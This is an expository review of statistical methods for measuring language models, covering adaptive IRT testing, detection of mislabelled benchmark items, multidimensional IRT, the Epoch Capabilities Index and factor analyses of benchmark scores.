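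In adaptive testing, a program estimates the model's ability after each answer and then picks the unused question that gives the most information at that estimate. The next question is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. The program stops after a fixed number of questions or when the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this to language models during training. The team, mostly from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, estimated question parameters for six benchmarks from the answers of 102 models. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each (copies saved during training). They fitted each benchmark separately because a single ability for all six gave worse results.

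The first measure was how far a model's estimated rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another meant to test the same capability, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense. The second was how much the estimates fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
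|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in rank error comes from switching from accuracy to estimated ability, and most of the reduction in fluctuation at 500 questions comes from choosing the questions adaptively. On MMLU, adaptive testing beat random sampling on both measures with a fiftieth as many questions. For one model on HellaSwag, a test that stopped once it reached a fixed precision needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. Earlier work such as tinyBenchmarks (2024) also used IRT to shrink benchmarks, but gave every model the same short test.

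Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that about ten adaptive questions can estimate the scores on three safety benchmarks, which cuts the cost by 97–99%. Ten random questions would save just as much, but IRT improves accuracy: the adaptive estimates had 18–34% less error than random ones. This advantage fell to 4–21% with 25 questions, and with 50, random questions did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

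Adaptive testing also works less well for models stronger than those used to estimate the parameters. If none of the 102 models solved a question, the estimation can only put it at the top of the difficulty scale with all the other unsolved ones. A much stronger new model quickly reaches these questions, and the program can't rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the parameters regularly, which still requires running newer models on the hard questions.

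### What a low or negative slope reveals

Suppose the answer key for a question lists B, but the correct answer is A. Strong models choose A and are marked wrong, while weak models sometimes choose B. The share of models that match the key then falls as ability rises, so the question has a negative slope in the two-parameter model. With a slope of a = −1 and a difficulty of b = 0, a model with an ability of −1 has a 73% chance of being marked correct, and one with an ability of 1 has a 27% chance.

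Many analysts, including Hofmann and colleagues, allow only positive slopes, so such a question gets a slope close to zero. Adaptive testing then rarely picks it, because a question's information depends on the square of its slope. In a session of 100 MMLU questions, random sampling included an average of 0.75 questions with known labelling errors, compared with 0.01 for Fluid Benchmarking.

To find faulty questions directly, Land and Bikel used the answers of their 114 models to fit two curves to each of 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. In one curve, an extremely able model would always agree with the answer key, and in the other it never would. The better the second curve fits compared with the first, the more suspicious the question. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key, compared with 72.5% of the 200 questions with the lowest slopes.

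These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. Land and Bikel decided which answer keys were wrong by using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to combine the judgements of several strong models. The method itself flags questions on which strong models reject the key, so the check may repeat any mistake those models share. They skipped this check for GPQA Diamond, whose science questions are hard to judge without expert knowledge, and assumed that its keys were right.

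Still, people can spot some of the errors without expert knowledge. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better in the key claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Land and Bikel trace many errors to automatic rules for building benchmarks, such as marking an answer as better because it follows a format. Other errors came from older datasets that later benchmarks copied without checking, and some questions had no single best answer.

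A sound question can also have a low slope if it depends on a different ability from most of the others. Deleting every such question would make a benchmark look more one-dimensional than the subject it covers. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an earlier, more cautious method called Fantastic Bugs, which uses the correlations between questions, and between each question and the total score, to decide which questions to review first.

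### Predicting difficulty from the text of a question

A new question's difficulty normally can't be estimated until many models have answered it. Truong and colleagues try to avoid this by predicting difficulty from the question's text, a method they call amortised calibration. The language model Llama-3-8B converts each question and a short description of its dataset into 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula turns these into a difficulty. The Rasch model predicted answers about as well with these difficulties as with difficulties estimated from the answers themselves.

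They also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. It writes 64 candidates, and a program keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. Adaptive testing needs many questions at every difficulty level, because a small collection soon runs out of suitable ones. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 5,236 questions in this study, adaptive testing reached a reliability of 95% after 31 questions. With a much smaller collection, 31 questions were not enough to reach that reliability.

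Across the datasets, adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions than random selection on average, and up to 86% fewer. These figures come from 200 simulated test-takers with abilities drawn from a normal distribution. Simulated test-takers follow the Rasch model, but real language models may not, so the reduction could be smaller in practice.

### Questions that depend on several abilities

Multidimensional IRT gives each test-taker more than one ability. With two, the formula becomes

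P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where d again makes the question harder and the two slopes determine how much each ability matters. A question about dosage in a medical text might have a large slope for reading and a smaller one for arithmetic.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fits such a model to 100 language models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks are meant to test reasoning and ten to test safety, but the estimation did not use these labels. Two main dimensions still emerged that largely matched the labels, and the same two emerged when Ai2 repeated the analysis.

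Developers usually group BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, with safety benchmarks, but its scores correlated 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and −0.06 with the safety dimension. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who is who before any age bias can show. A low score may therefore partly reflect poor reading.

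BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the answers that Ai2 had held back. A simpler method, which assumes that a model does about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark, predicted 70%. This baseline ignores differences in question difficulty, so we can't tell how much of the 9-point gain comes from estimating two abilities instead of one. The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their results on the held-back questions.

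Keeping only the most informative 10% of the questions gave nearly the same picture of the models' safety and reasoning as the full set. Ai2 warns that the dimensions depend on the 16 benchmarks it chose and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier. It also points out that a developer could use the same estimates to remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a test that an unsafe model could pass.

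Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately on each of their eight safety benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on these estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the gains and losses partly cancel in an average over all eight benchmarks. The researchers admit that they can't clearly tell from their data whether there are two factors or three.

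### Few test-takers, and many of them related

Test builders developed IRT for exams with thousands of human test-takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and far fewer test-takers, and that AI models' abilities may form clusters instead of a smooth distribution.

Slopes are especially hard to estimate from few models. If all the stronger models happen to get a question right and all the weaker ones get it wrong, the best-fitting slope is infinite. To measure this problem, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in one half, and estimated those questions' slopes again in the other. The questions kept only 38% of their original slope on HarmBench and 28% on AdvBench. Priors that discourage extreme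 values raised these figures to 76% and 68%.

Adding dimensions makes estimation harder still. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted two-dimensional models to 15 small benchmarks. On 14 of them, separate runs of the same estimation gave inconsistent results, so the results could not be used to measure difficulty.

A long list of models may contain few that are independent of one another. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Related models often share training data and tend to make the same mistakes, but the standard calculation treats each as independent evidence. A question that suits one large family will therefore look easier than it is for other models. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by choosing models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. Hofmann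 and colleagues left close relatives of their six test models out of the calibration.

Questions can depend on one another too. Suppose the 40 well-matched questions from the earlier example are about ten texts, with four questions each, and a model gets all four right or all four wrong depending on whether it interprets the text correctly. The test then contains only ten independent pieces of evidence. The reported standard error is still 0.32, but the real one is 0.63. A program that stops testing at a chosen precision would stop much too early.

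### Good predictions do not show what θ is

Truong and colleagues support the Rasch model with a prediction test. They estimated a model's score from 50 questions and used it to predict the model's answers to another 50. They measured how often a right answer had received a higher predicted chance than a wrong one; guessing would give 0.5. The Rasch model reached 0.78 and the average score 0.5. But the average score predicts the same chance for every question, so it can't be used to predict which ones a given model will get right.

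Most of the Rasch model's predictive success comes from question difficulty. Truong and colleagues found that the share of models that solved each question accounts for much of the predictive power, even with no information about the model being tested. Good predictions therefore reveal little about whether ability is one thing or several, because hard questions are hard for nearly every model. Giving each model a separate ability for each dataset raised the predictive score on held-back answers only from 0.83 to 0.87. Truong and colleagues interpret the simpler version's good fit as evidence that a single ability explains the answers well. But we would expect the same fit if the predictions depended mostly on difficulty and the models had several distinct but closely correlated abilities.

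Short tests are similarly weak evidence that a benchmark measures a single ability. Suppose a benchmark is half mathematics and half law, and the two skills are unrelated. A one-dimensional IRT model will still produce a θ that blends the two. A well-chosen short test may reproduce the full score with far fewer questions, but it will measure the same blend. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say of their own results that fewer questions can recover the benchmark's score, but that whether the score predicts safe behaviour in use is a separate question.

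Hofmann and colleagues predicted ranks on a different benchmark, which is harder and gives better evidence that the score captures something beyond one set of questions. However, they tested checkpoints from training runs, and models usually improve at many things during training. A number that only tracked training progress would probably also predict the ranks fairly well.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, notes that adding dimensions to a model can improve its predictions without showing what those dimensions are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise say their factor names summarize which benchmarks group together, and that they have not validated them as constructs.

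Truong and colleagues knew roughly how much computation had gone into training 67 models. Using only this to predict the abilities of models left out of the fit, they reached 0.82 on new questions. They suggest that θ, usually read as ability, might measure how closely a model matches the internet text it was trained on, and that a difficult question might be one that resembles little of that text. If so, a high θ on a reasoning benchmark could reflect familiarity with similar problems more than reasoning. The table of right and wrong answers would look the same in either case. They propose checking whether a question's distance from the training text predicts its difficulty, but leave that to future studies.

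## The Epoch Capabilities Index: putting whole benchmarks on one scale

To estimate how hard each question is, an analyst has to know which AI models got it right, but many developers publish only total scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each whole benchmark as one item with a score between 0% and 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach. Google DeepMind paid for the study and some of its researchers took part, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as Epoch's own independent product.

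The method is meant to deal with the short useful life of benchmarks. A benchmark can't distinguish a good model from a better one if both score about 0% or both score about 100%. Epoch AI notes that models move from one extreme to the other so quickly that no single benchmark shows progress over many years. A chain of overlapping benchmarks might show progress over that longer period.

### One curve for each benchmark

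The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. This is the two-parameter model, with the same logistic function σ, except that it predicts a share of points instead of the chance of one right answer.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

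| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both benchmarks. Multiplying 4.6 by the slopes gives 0.37 and 0.97, which the logistic function converts to predicted scores of 59% and 72%. The 13-point difference comes entirely from the benchmarks' different slopes.

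Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a sign of how much a benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one needs only a little more capability to do most of them, so the score rises steeply. If they range from easy to very hard, the score rises slowly. A steep benchmark therefore detects smaller differences between models than a shallow one, but over a narrower range of capability.

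The curve also simplifies by having no floor for guessing and by rising to 100%, even though errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below that.

### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose an old model, A, scored 73% on an easy benchmark, and a new model, B, scored 50% on a hard one. Nobody ran either model on the other benchmark. A third model, L, scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume both benchmarks' slopes are 0.1.

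L's 88% on the easy benchmark puts it 20 points above that benchmark's difficulty, because σ(0.1 × 20) = 0.88. Its 27% on the hard benchmark puts it 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark is 30 points harder than the easy one. A's 73% puts it 10 points above the easy benchmark, and B's 50% puts it level with the hard one, so B is 20 points more capable than A despite its lower score. For the missing results, the equation predicts 95% for B on the easy benchmark and 12% for A on the hard one.

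In this example, the comparison of A and B depends on L. If L's developer had trained it on questions like those in the hard benchmark, raising its score there from 27% to 50%, the hard benchmark would seem only 20 points harder than the easy one. B's lead over A would shrink to 10 points, although neither A nor B had changed. When the slopes are unknown, the analyst has to estimate both the gap in difficulty and the ratio of the slopes, which takes at least two shared models of different capability, and more if the scores are noisy.

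Epoch AI's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. These definitions depend on each other, but a program can estimate both quantities together from one table of scores. "Difficult" here means difficult for the AI models in the table, and people might find the same benchmark easy.

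### The 2025 version

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch had run some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond. The other scores came from outside sources, which did not always test models in the same way. When a model had several scores on one benchmark from different set-ups, they used the highest. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to link the benchmarks together.

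The researchers fitted the equation by least squares, finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. They also added a penalty on large parameter values (L² regularisation) to discourage extreme estimates.

The estimates are still least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. If every model scores close to 0%, all the data lie on the flat part of the curve, where hard and extremely hard benchmarks produce similar scores. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

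As in the Rasch model, the scores can't determine where zero is on the scale. They also can't determine the size of a unit, because doubling all the slopes and halving all the capabilities and difficulties leaves each product α(C − D) the same. Ho and colleagues set both by convention, giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This left 253 parameters to estimate, or about one for every five scores.

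On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. ECI rescales these values to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, using a linear conversion like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The gap of 0.84 between those two models becomes 20 points, so GPT-4, which is 0.21 below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is 5 points below it on ECI, at 125. The choice of 130 is arbitrary, and Epoch AI says it may revisit these reference points.

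### The Bayesian version

Epoch later replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit. The change seems to have come after September 2026, since an Epoch AI analysis of data from 1 September still computed its intervals by bootstrapping, which repeats the estimation on resampled data, in this case 500 times. Both versions use the same equation for the expected score, but the Bayesian version also explicitly models how far actual scores scatter around that value.

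If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation of the actual score is

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's own noise level (a number, not the logistic function). On a benchmark with σ_b = 0.1, scores scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, by 6 points around 90% and by 2 points around 99%. This makes sense, because a score has less room to vary near the top or bottom of the scale. Least squares treats a miss of 5 points the same everywhere. In the Bayesian version, it counts for more at 99% than at 50%, and for less on a benchmark with a lot of noise.

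The scatter follows a beta distribution, which is confined to values between 0 and 1:

score ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ), with κ = (1 − 4σ_b²)/(4σ_b²)

A larger κ means less scatter, and σ_b = 0.1 gives κ = 24. The beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch first raises scores below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers scores above 0.999 to 0.999.

Dividing a benchmark's scatter, σ_b, by the steepness of its curve gives roughly the standard error, in ECI points, of locating a model from one score. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have σ_b = 0.1, the standard error for a model at 145.4 is about 5 points from a WeirdML score and 1.9 from an ARC-AGI score. For a model at 165, the errors are about 6.6 and 7.6. WeirdML is now slightly more precise because ARC-AGI has become too easy, with an expected score of 98%. A benchmark's weight in ECI therefore depends on the model being measured, unlike the fixed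 percentages in the Artificial Analysis index.

Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores near the ends of the scale provide very little information. If a model qualifies, Epoch uses all its scores, including those outside that range. A new model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark could not get an ECI until harder benchmarks were available.

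A Bayesian fit also needs priors. Those for capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range, so they have little influence. For the slopes and noise levels, the fit estimates typical values from all the benchmarks together. A benchmark with few scores gets values close to these unless its data clearly support different ones. The fit uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumptions about how capability depends on a model's release date, developer or training computation.

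The result is a large set of plausible combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, called posterior draws. Epoch AI rescales each draw separately so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model's ECI is its average score across the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those scores.

The two reference models therefore have no interval. Suppose one draw puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.8, GPT-5 at 2.6 and a third model at 3.0 on the raw scale. The third model's ECI is then 160. If another draw puts them at 1.9, 2.6 and 3.0, the third model's ECI is 161.4, although only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's raw value has changed. Fixing the two models moves the uncertainty about them into every other model's interval, so their lack of an interval doesn't mean that Epoch knows exactly how capable they are.

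### Values and intervals

According to Epoch AI, the index included 41 benchmarks in June 2026. These are some of the values from 1 September 2026, before the index included GPT-6 Astra. The intervals come from the older bootstrap method.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
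| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | none |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |

The top four models are within 1.4 points of one another, and each interval is about 6 points wide, so their order means little. Strictly, checking whether two models' intervals overlap isn't enough to compare them, because their scores share some of the error. A draw in which the two reference models are closer together on the raw scale raises all the top models' scores. The difference between two of them may therefore be more certain than either score.

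Intervals are narrow for models close to a reference model and can be very wide for models far from one. GPT-5.1 scores 149.6, with an interval of 148.5 to 150.8. A small model from April 2023, stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, scores 54.3, with an interval of 32.6 to 71.8. Qwen3-Max, a much newer model, scores 143.8, but its interval is 140.5 to 157.8, perhaps because it has few informative benchmark scores.

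All of these intervals are calculated assuming the equation is correct. They reflect noise in the scores, but not the possibility that a model has two or three distinct capabilities, or that another organisation would have chosen different benchmarks.

### How well one number predicts the scores

Ho and colleagues measured the share of variation in each benchmark's scores that the equation explains, known as R². It averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Across all scores, the equation's typical error was about 10 percentage points, based on the mean squared error.

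This is better evidence for a common capability than item response theory's success in predicting single answers, much of which came from knowing which questions were hard. Within one benchmark, the difficulty is the same for every model, so the equation can predict differences between models only from their capabilities. But this is not a severe test, because each model's capability was estimated partly from the same scores it is used to predict, and some models had only four scores.

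On two benchmarks, the equation errs in opposite directions for Claude and Gemini models. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower. On GeoBench, where models identify countries from images, several Claude models score lower than predicted and Gemini models score higher. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

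Errors of this kind violate local independence, because a Claude model that scores higher than predicted on one coding benchmark will probably do so on others. Ho and colleagues cite a principal components analysis of nearly the same data, which likewise found a second pattern of strengths that is common among Claude models.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show some of what the general index leaves out. According to Epoch, a model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

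### A trait or an index?

The equation is reflective, meaning that one capability has to account for all of a model's scores. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Epoch also describes ECI as measuring a trait, comparing it to an IQ test and saying it is meant to capture "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". In its overview, however, Epoch calls ECI "a composite metric".

The reflective equation has a practical advantage when benchmarks change. When Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests, scores on its index fell, but a low score on a new, hard benchmark needn't lower a model's ECI, because the fit gives that benchmark a high difficulty. Existing ECI values shift slightly whenever Epoch adds data, because it estimates everything together. If ECI measures a trait, these shifts are corrections to the estimate of that trait.

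But ECI also depends on how the questions are divided into benchmarks. Suppose a model takes four benchmarks with equal slopes and noise. Three of them put it at 150 and the fourth, a coding benchmark, puts it at 158, so the combined estimate is about 152. Now suppose the fourth benchmark's owner publishes its two halves as separate benchmarks, and the model does equally well on both. The estimate rises to about 153.2, although the model has answered the same questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark in effect doubles its weight.

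This wouldn't be a problem under a correct reflective model. If the errors on the two halves were independent, each half would be separate evidence with its own noise, and together they would carry about as much information as the whole. But an AI model's particular strength at coding raises its scores on both halves, so the errors aren't independent. The Bayesian version gives each benchmark its own noise level but still treats errors on different benchmarks as independent, so it would count that strength twice and report too narrow an interval.

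Ho and colleagues suggest using results on individual questions instead, so that how the questions are grouped into benchmarks would not matter. But benchmarks with more questions would then have more influence, as in a plain average over all questions. To avoid this, the statistical model would have to account for whatever the questions in one benchmark have in common.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and it leaves out those with Elo ratings because the method needs scores between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues think their own set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Judging by GeoBench, a set with many more image tasks would presumably raise Gemini models' scores relative to those of Claude models.

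They tested how much this matters by repeatedly dropping a random group of benchmarks and refitting. With all the benchmarks, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the original scale. Over 100 refits, the median was 0.54, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so this estimate doesn't depend on one or two benchmarks. But random subsets of a collection that leans towards mathematics will usually lean the same way, so the test can't show what a differently chosen collection would give.

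Another check comes closer to testing whether different benchmarks measure the same thing. Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks for which leading developers had reported scores with ten for which they had not. They thought developers might have trained specifically for the first group. Models' estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on that group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large. This is mild evidence against inflated scores. It is weaker evidence for a common trait, because the comparison averages over all models, and the two groups could rank individual models quite differently without changing that average.

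Anthropic has an internal version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, Anthropic took Epoch's code and added its own data, for a total of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores cannot be compared with the public ones because few results connect the two sets of benchmarks. On the reflective reading, both sets measure the same capability, so more shared results would make the scores comparable. If the sets measure different things, more shared results would only produce another composite.

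ECI estimates a trait if its equation is right, and is an unusually well-constructed index if it isn't. The residuals for Claude and Gemini models show that the equation isn't exactly right, so the result depends on which benchmarks are included and how questions are grouped into them. These choices matter most when comparing models with different strengths, and much less when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5.

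### Why the authors use one number anyway

Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that capability is a single quantity, "which is of course not the case", as they write themselves. Epoch AI calls the assumption "over-simplified". They made it mainly because hardly anyone had tried to combine benchmarks this way, and they wanted to find out whether the simplest version would produce anything useful. The method also needs few resources, because it reuses published results and doesn't need people to vote on models' answers.

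They argue that it proved useful because the capability estimates predict most benchmark scores well and rank models in line with users' experience, placing GPT-5 above the earlier o3, for example. The researchers also use the estimates to measure how fast training methods improve. They calculate that the computation needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year, broadly in line with earlier work.

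The strongest of these arguments is that ECI predicts benchmark scores well. Almost any average of benchmark scores would put GPT-5 above o3. The estimate for training methods is too uncertain to confirm much, since the figures for three model families ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement. But even a number that predicts benchmark scores perfectly might not measure what people mean by capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the trait behind ECI as a "propensity to get high scores across benchmarks" and calls this a distorted reflection of general capability.

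Ho and colleagues suggest estimating several capabilities for each model as a next step. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent project, has since done this with axes for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. Four of its ten runs settled on a somewhat different solution that placed the human comparison groups differently, so adding axes also made the results less certain.

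## How many dimensions benchmark scores contain

ECI's equation uses a single capability number for each model. To find out how many numbers a table of scores needs, researchers mostly use principal component analysis or factor analysis. Both start from the correlations between tests and give similar-looking results, but only factor analysis models what causes the scores.

### Principal components and factors

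Principal component analysis condenses many scores into a few weighted sums. The analyst first standardises each test's scores to a variance of 1, so three tests have a total variance of 3. The first component is the weighted sum that accounts for as much of this total as possible. The second component accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on, until there are as many components as tests.

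In the earlier example with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the first component accounts for 76% of the variance, and the other two for 15% and 9%. If the tests were unrelated, each component would account for a third. Any table of scores yields components, so the calculation alone can't show that one of them is a trait.

Factor analysis assumes the reflective model and treats one or more latent variables as factors. The factors only have to explain the variance that the tests share. In the example, the trait accounts for 65% of the variance on average, while the first component accounts for 76% because it also includes part of each test's error. Kearns argues that components therefore fit the observed benchmarks too closely and predict new ones less well.

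Analysts often use two indices to measure how well a factor model matches the correlations between tests. The comparative fit index (CFI) runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means the model fits no better than assuming that the tests are unrelated. By a common rule of thumb, it should be at least 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is 0 for a perfect match and should be below about 0.06 or 0.08.

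With either method, the analyst must decide how many dimensions to keep. Even unrelated tests correlate slightly by chance, so the first component always looks somewhat larger than the rest. Parallel analysis corrects for this by running the same calculation on tables of random numbers. In Zhu's data, the 12 benchmarks had a total variance of 12, and the first component accounted for 9.53 of it, or 79%. In 95% of the random tables, the first component accounted for less than 1.79. No other component was larger than its random counterpart, so Zhu kept one factor.

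### Earlier counts: three factors, one factor, a few components

Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers extracted three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), a difference that a single capability score would hide.

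But 29 language models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. As a check, Burnell and colleagues ran a Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples. It sorted most of the tasks into the same three groups.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They expected their 12 tests to show a general factor above four narrower abilities: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, knowledge of other subjects, and reading. This structure failed because it gave two of the narrower abilities a negative error variance, which is impossible. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor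 model didn't fit well either.

The structure that did fit (CFI 0.984) had a general factor for all 12 tests, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and extra correlations between three pairs of tests. Ilić and Gignac chose it after seeing the data, so the good fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted the structure. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in typical studies of people.

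Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU. The three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they hardly count as separate evidence. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their narrow range of tests, which included no spatial tests, may have inflated the general factor.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used principal components to predict how models would do on complex tasks. They tested 77 base models (models with no further training as assistants) from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three for about 97%. They interpreted these three as general capability, reasoning and programming.

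Only one of the eight benchmarks, HumanEval, tested programming. Principal component analysis can give the peculiarities of a single test their own component, while factor analysis would treat them as that test's error. So the programming component alone is weak evidence of an ability that other coding tests would share. Ruan and colleagues offer better evidence. They found that programming scores helped predict how well models work as agents, on benchmarks they had not used to calculate the components.

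### Epoch's second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applies principal component analysis to the data behind ECI, which then covered 39 benchmarks. Epoch left out benchmarks created before 2023 and models with fewer than eight scores. If a model had scores at several reasoning settings, Epoch used the highest. Principal component analysis requires a complete table, so Epoch filled each remaining gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models.

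The first component accounted for about half of the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly similar. Among the 12 benchmarks that mattered most, they ranged from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. A model therefore scores high on this component by doing well on nearly every benchmark.

The second component has positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. In the parallel analysis, this component was only borderline, and the remaining ones looked like noise.

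The five models that score highest on the component are all Anthropic's Claude models, even though the calculation did not use developers' names. This makes the component less likely to be a fluke, but the five models are closely related, so they are not five independent observations.

Estimating the missing scores probably made the benchmark scores look more one-dimensional than they are. If a model has no score on a video benchmark, its estimated score comes from models that resemble it on other tests, so the estimate can't show that the model is unusually bad at video compared with those models.

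### Testing six structures on over 4,000 models

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compares rival structures on a much larger sample, 4,287 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. It uses the models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), science (GPQA), mathematics (MATH Level 5), mixed reasoning tasks (BBH), multi-step informal reasoning (MuSR) and following instructions (IFEval). The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions, too many to fit at once, so the researchers repeatedly drew smaller sets, fitted the structures to each and combined the results.

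The AUC in the table is the same measure Truong and colleagues used to assess the Rasch model's predictions. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Hardy and colleagues calculated the AUC in the table on held-out answers.

| Structure | What it assumes | AUC | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| One general factor | A single ability behind all answers | 0.90 | 0.06 |
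| Hierarchical | A general ability that affects answers only through six benchmark abilities | 0.94 | 0.05 |
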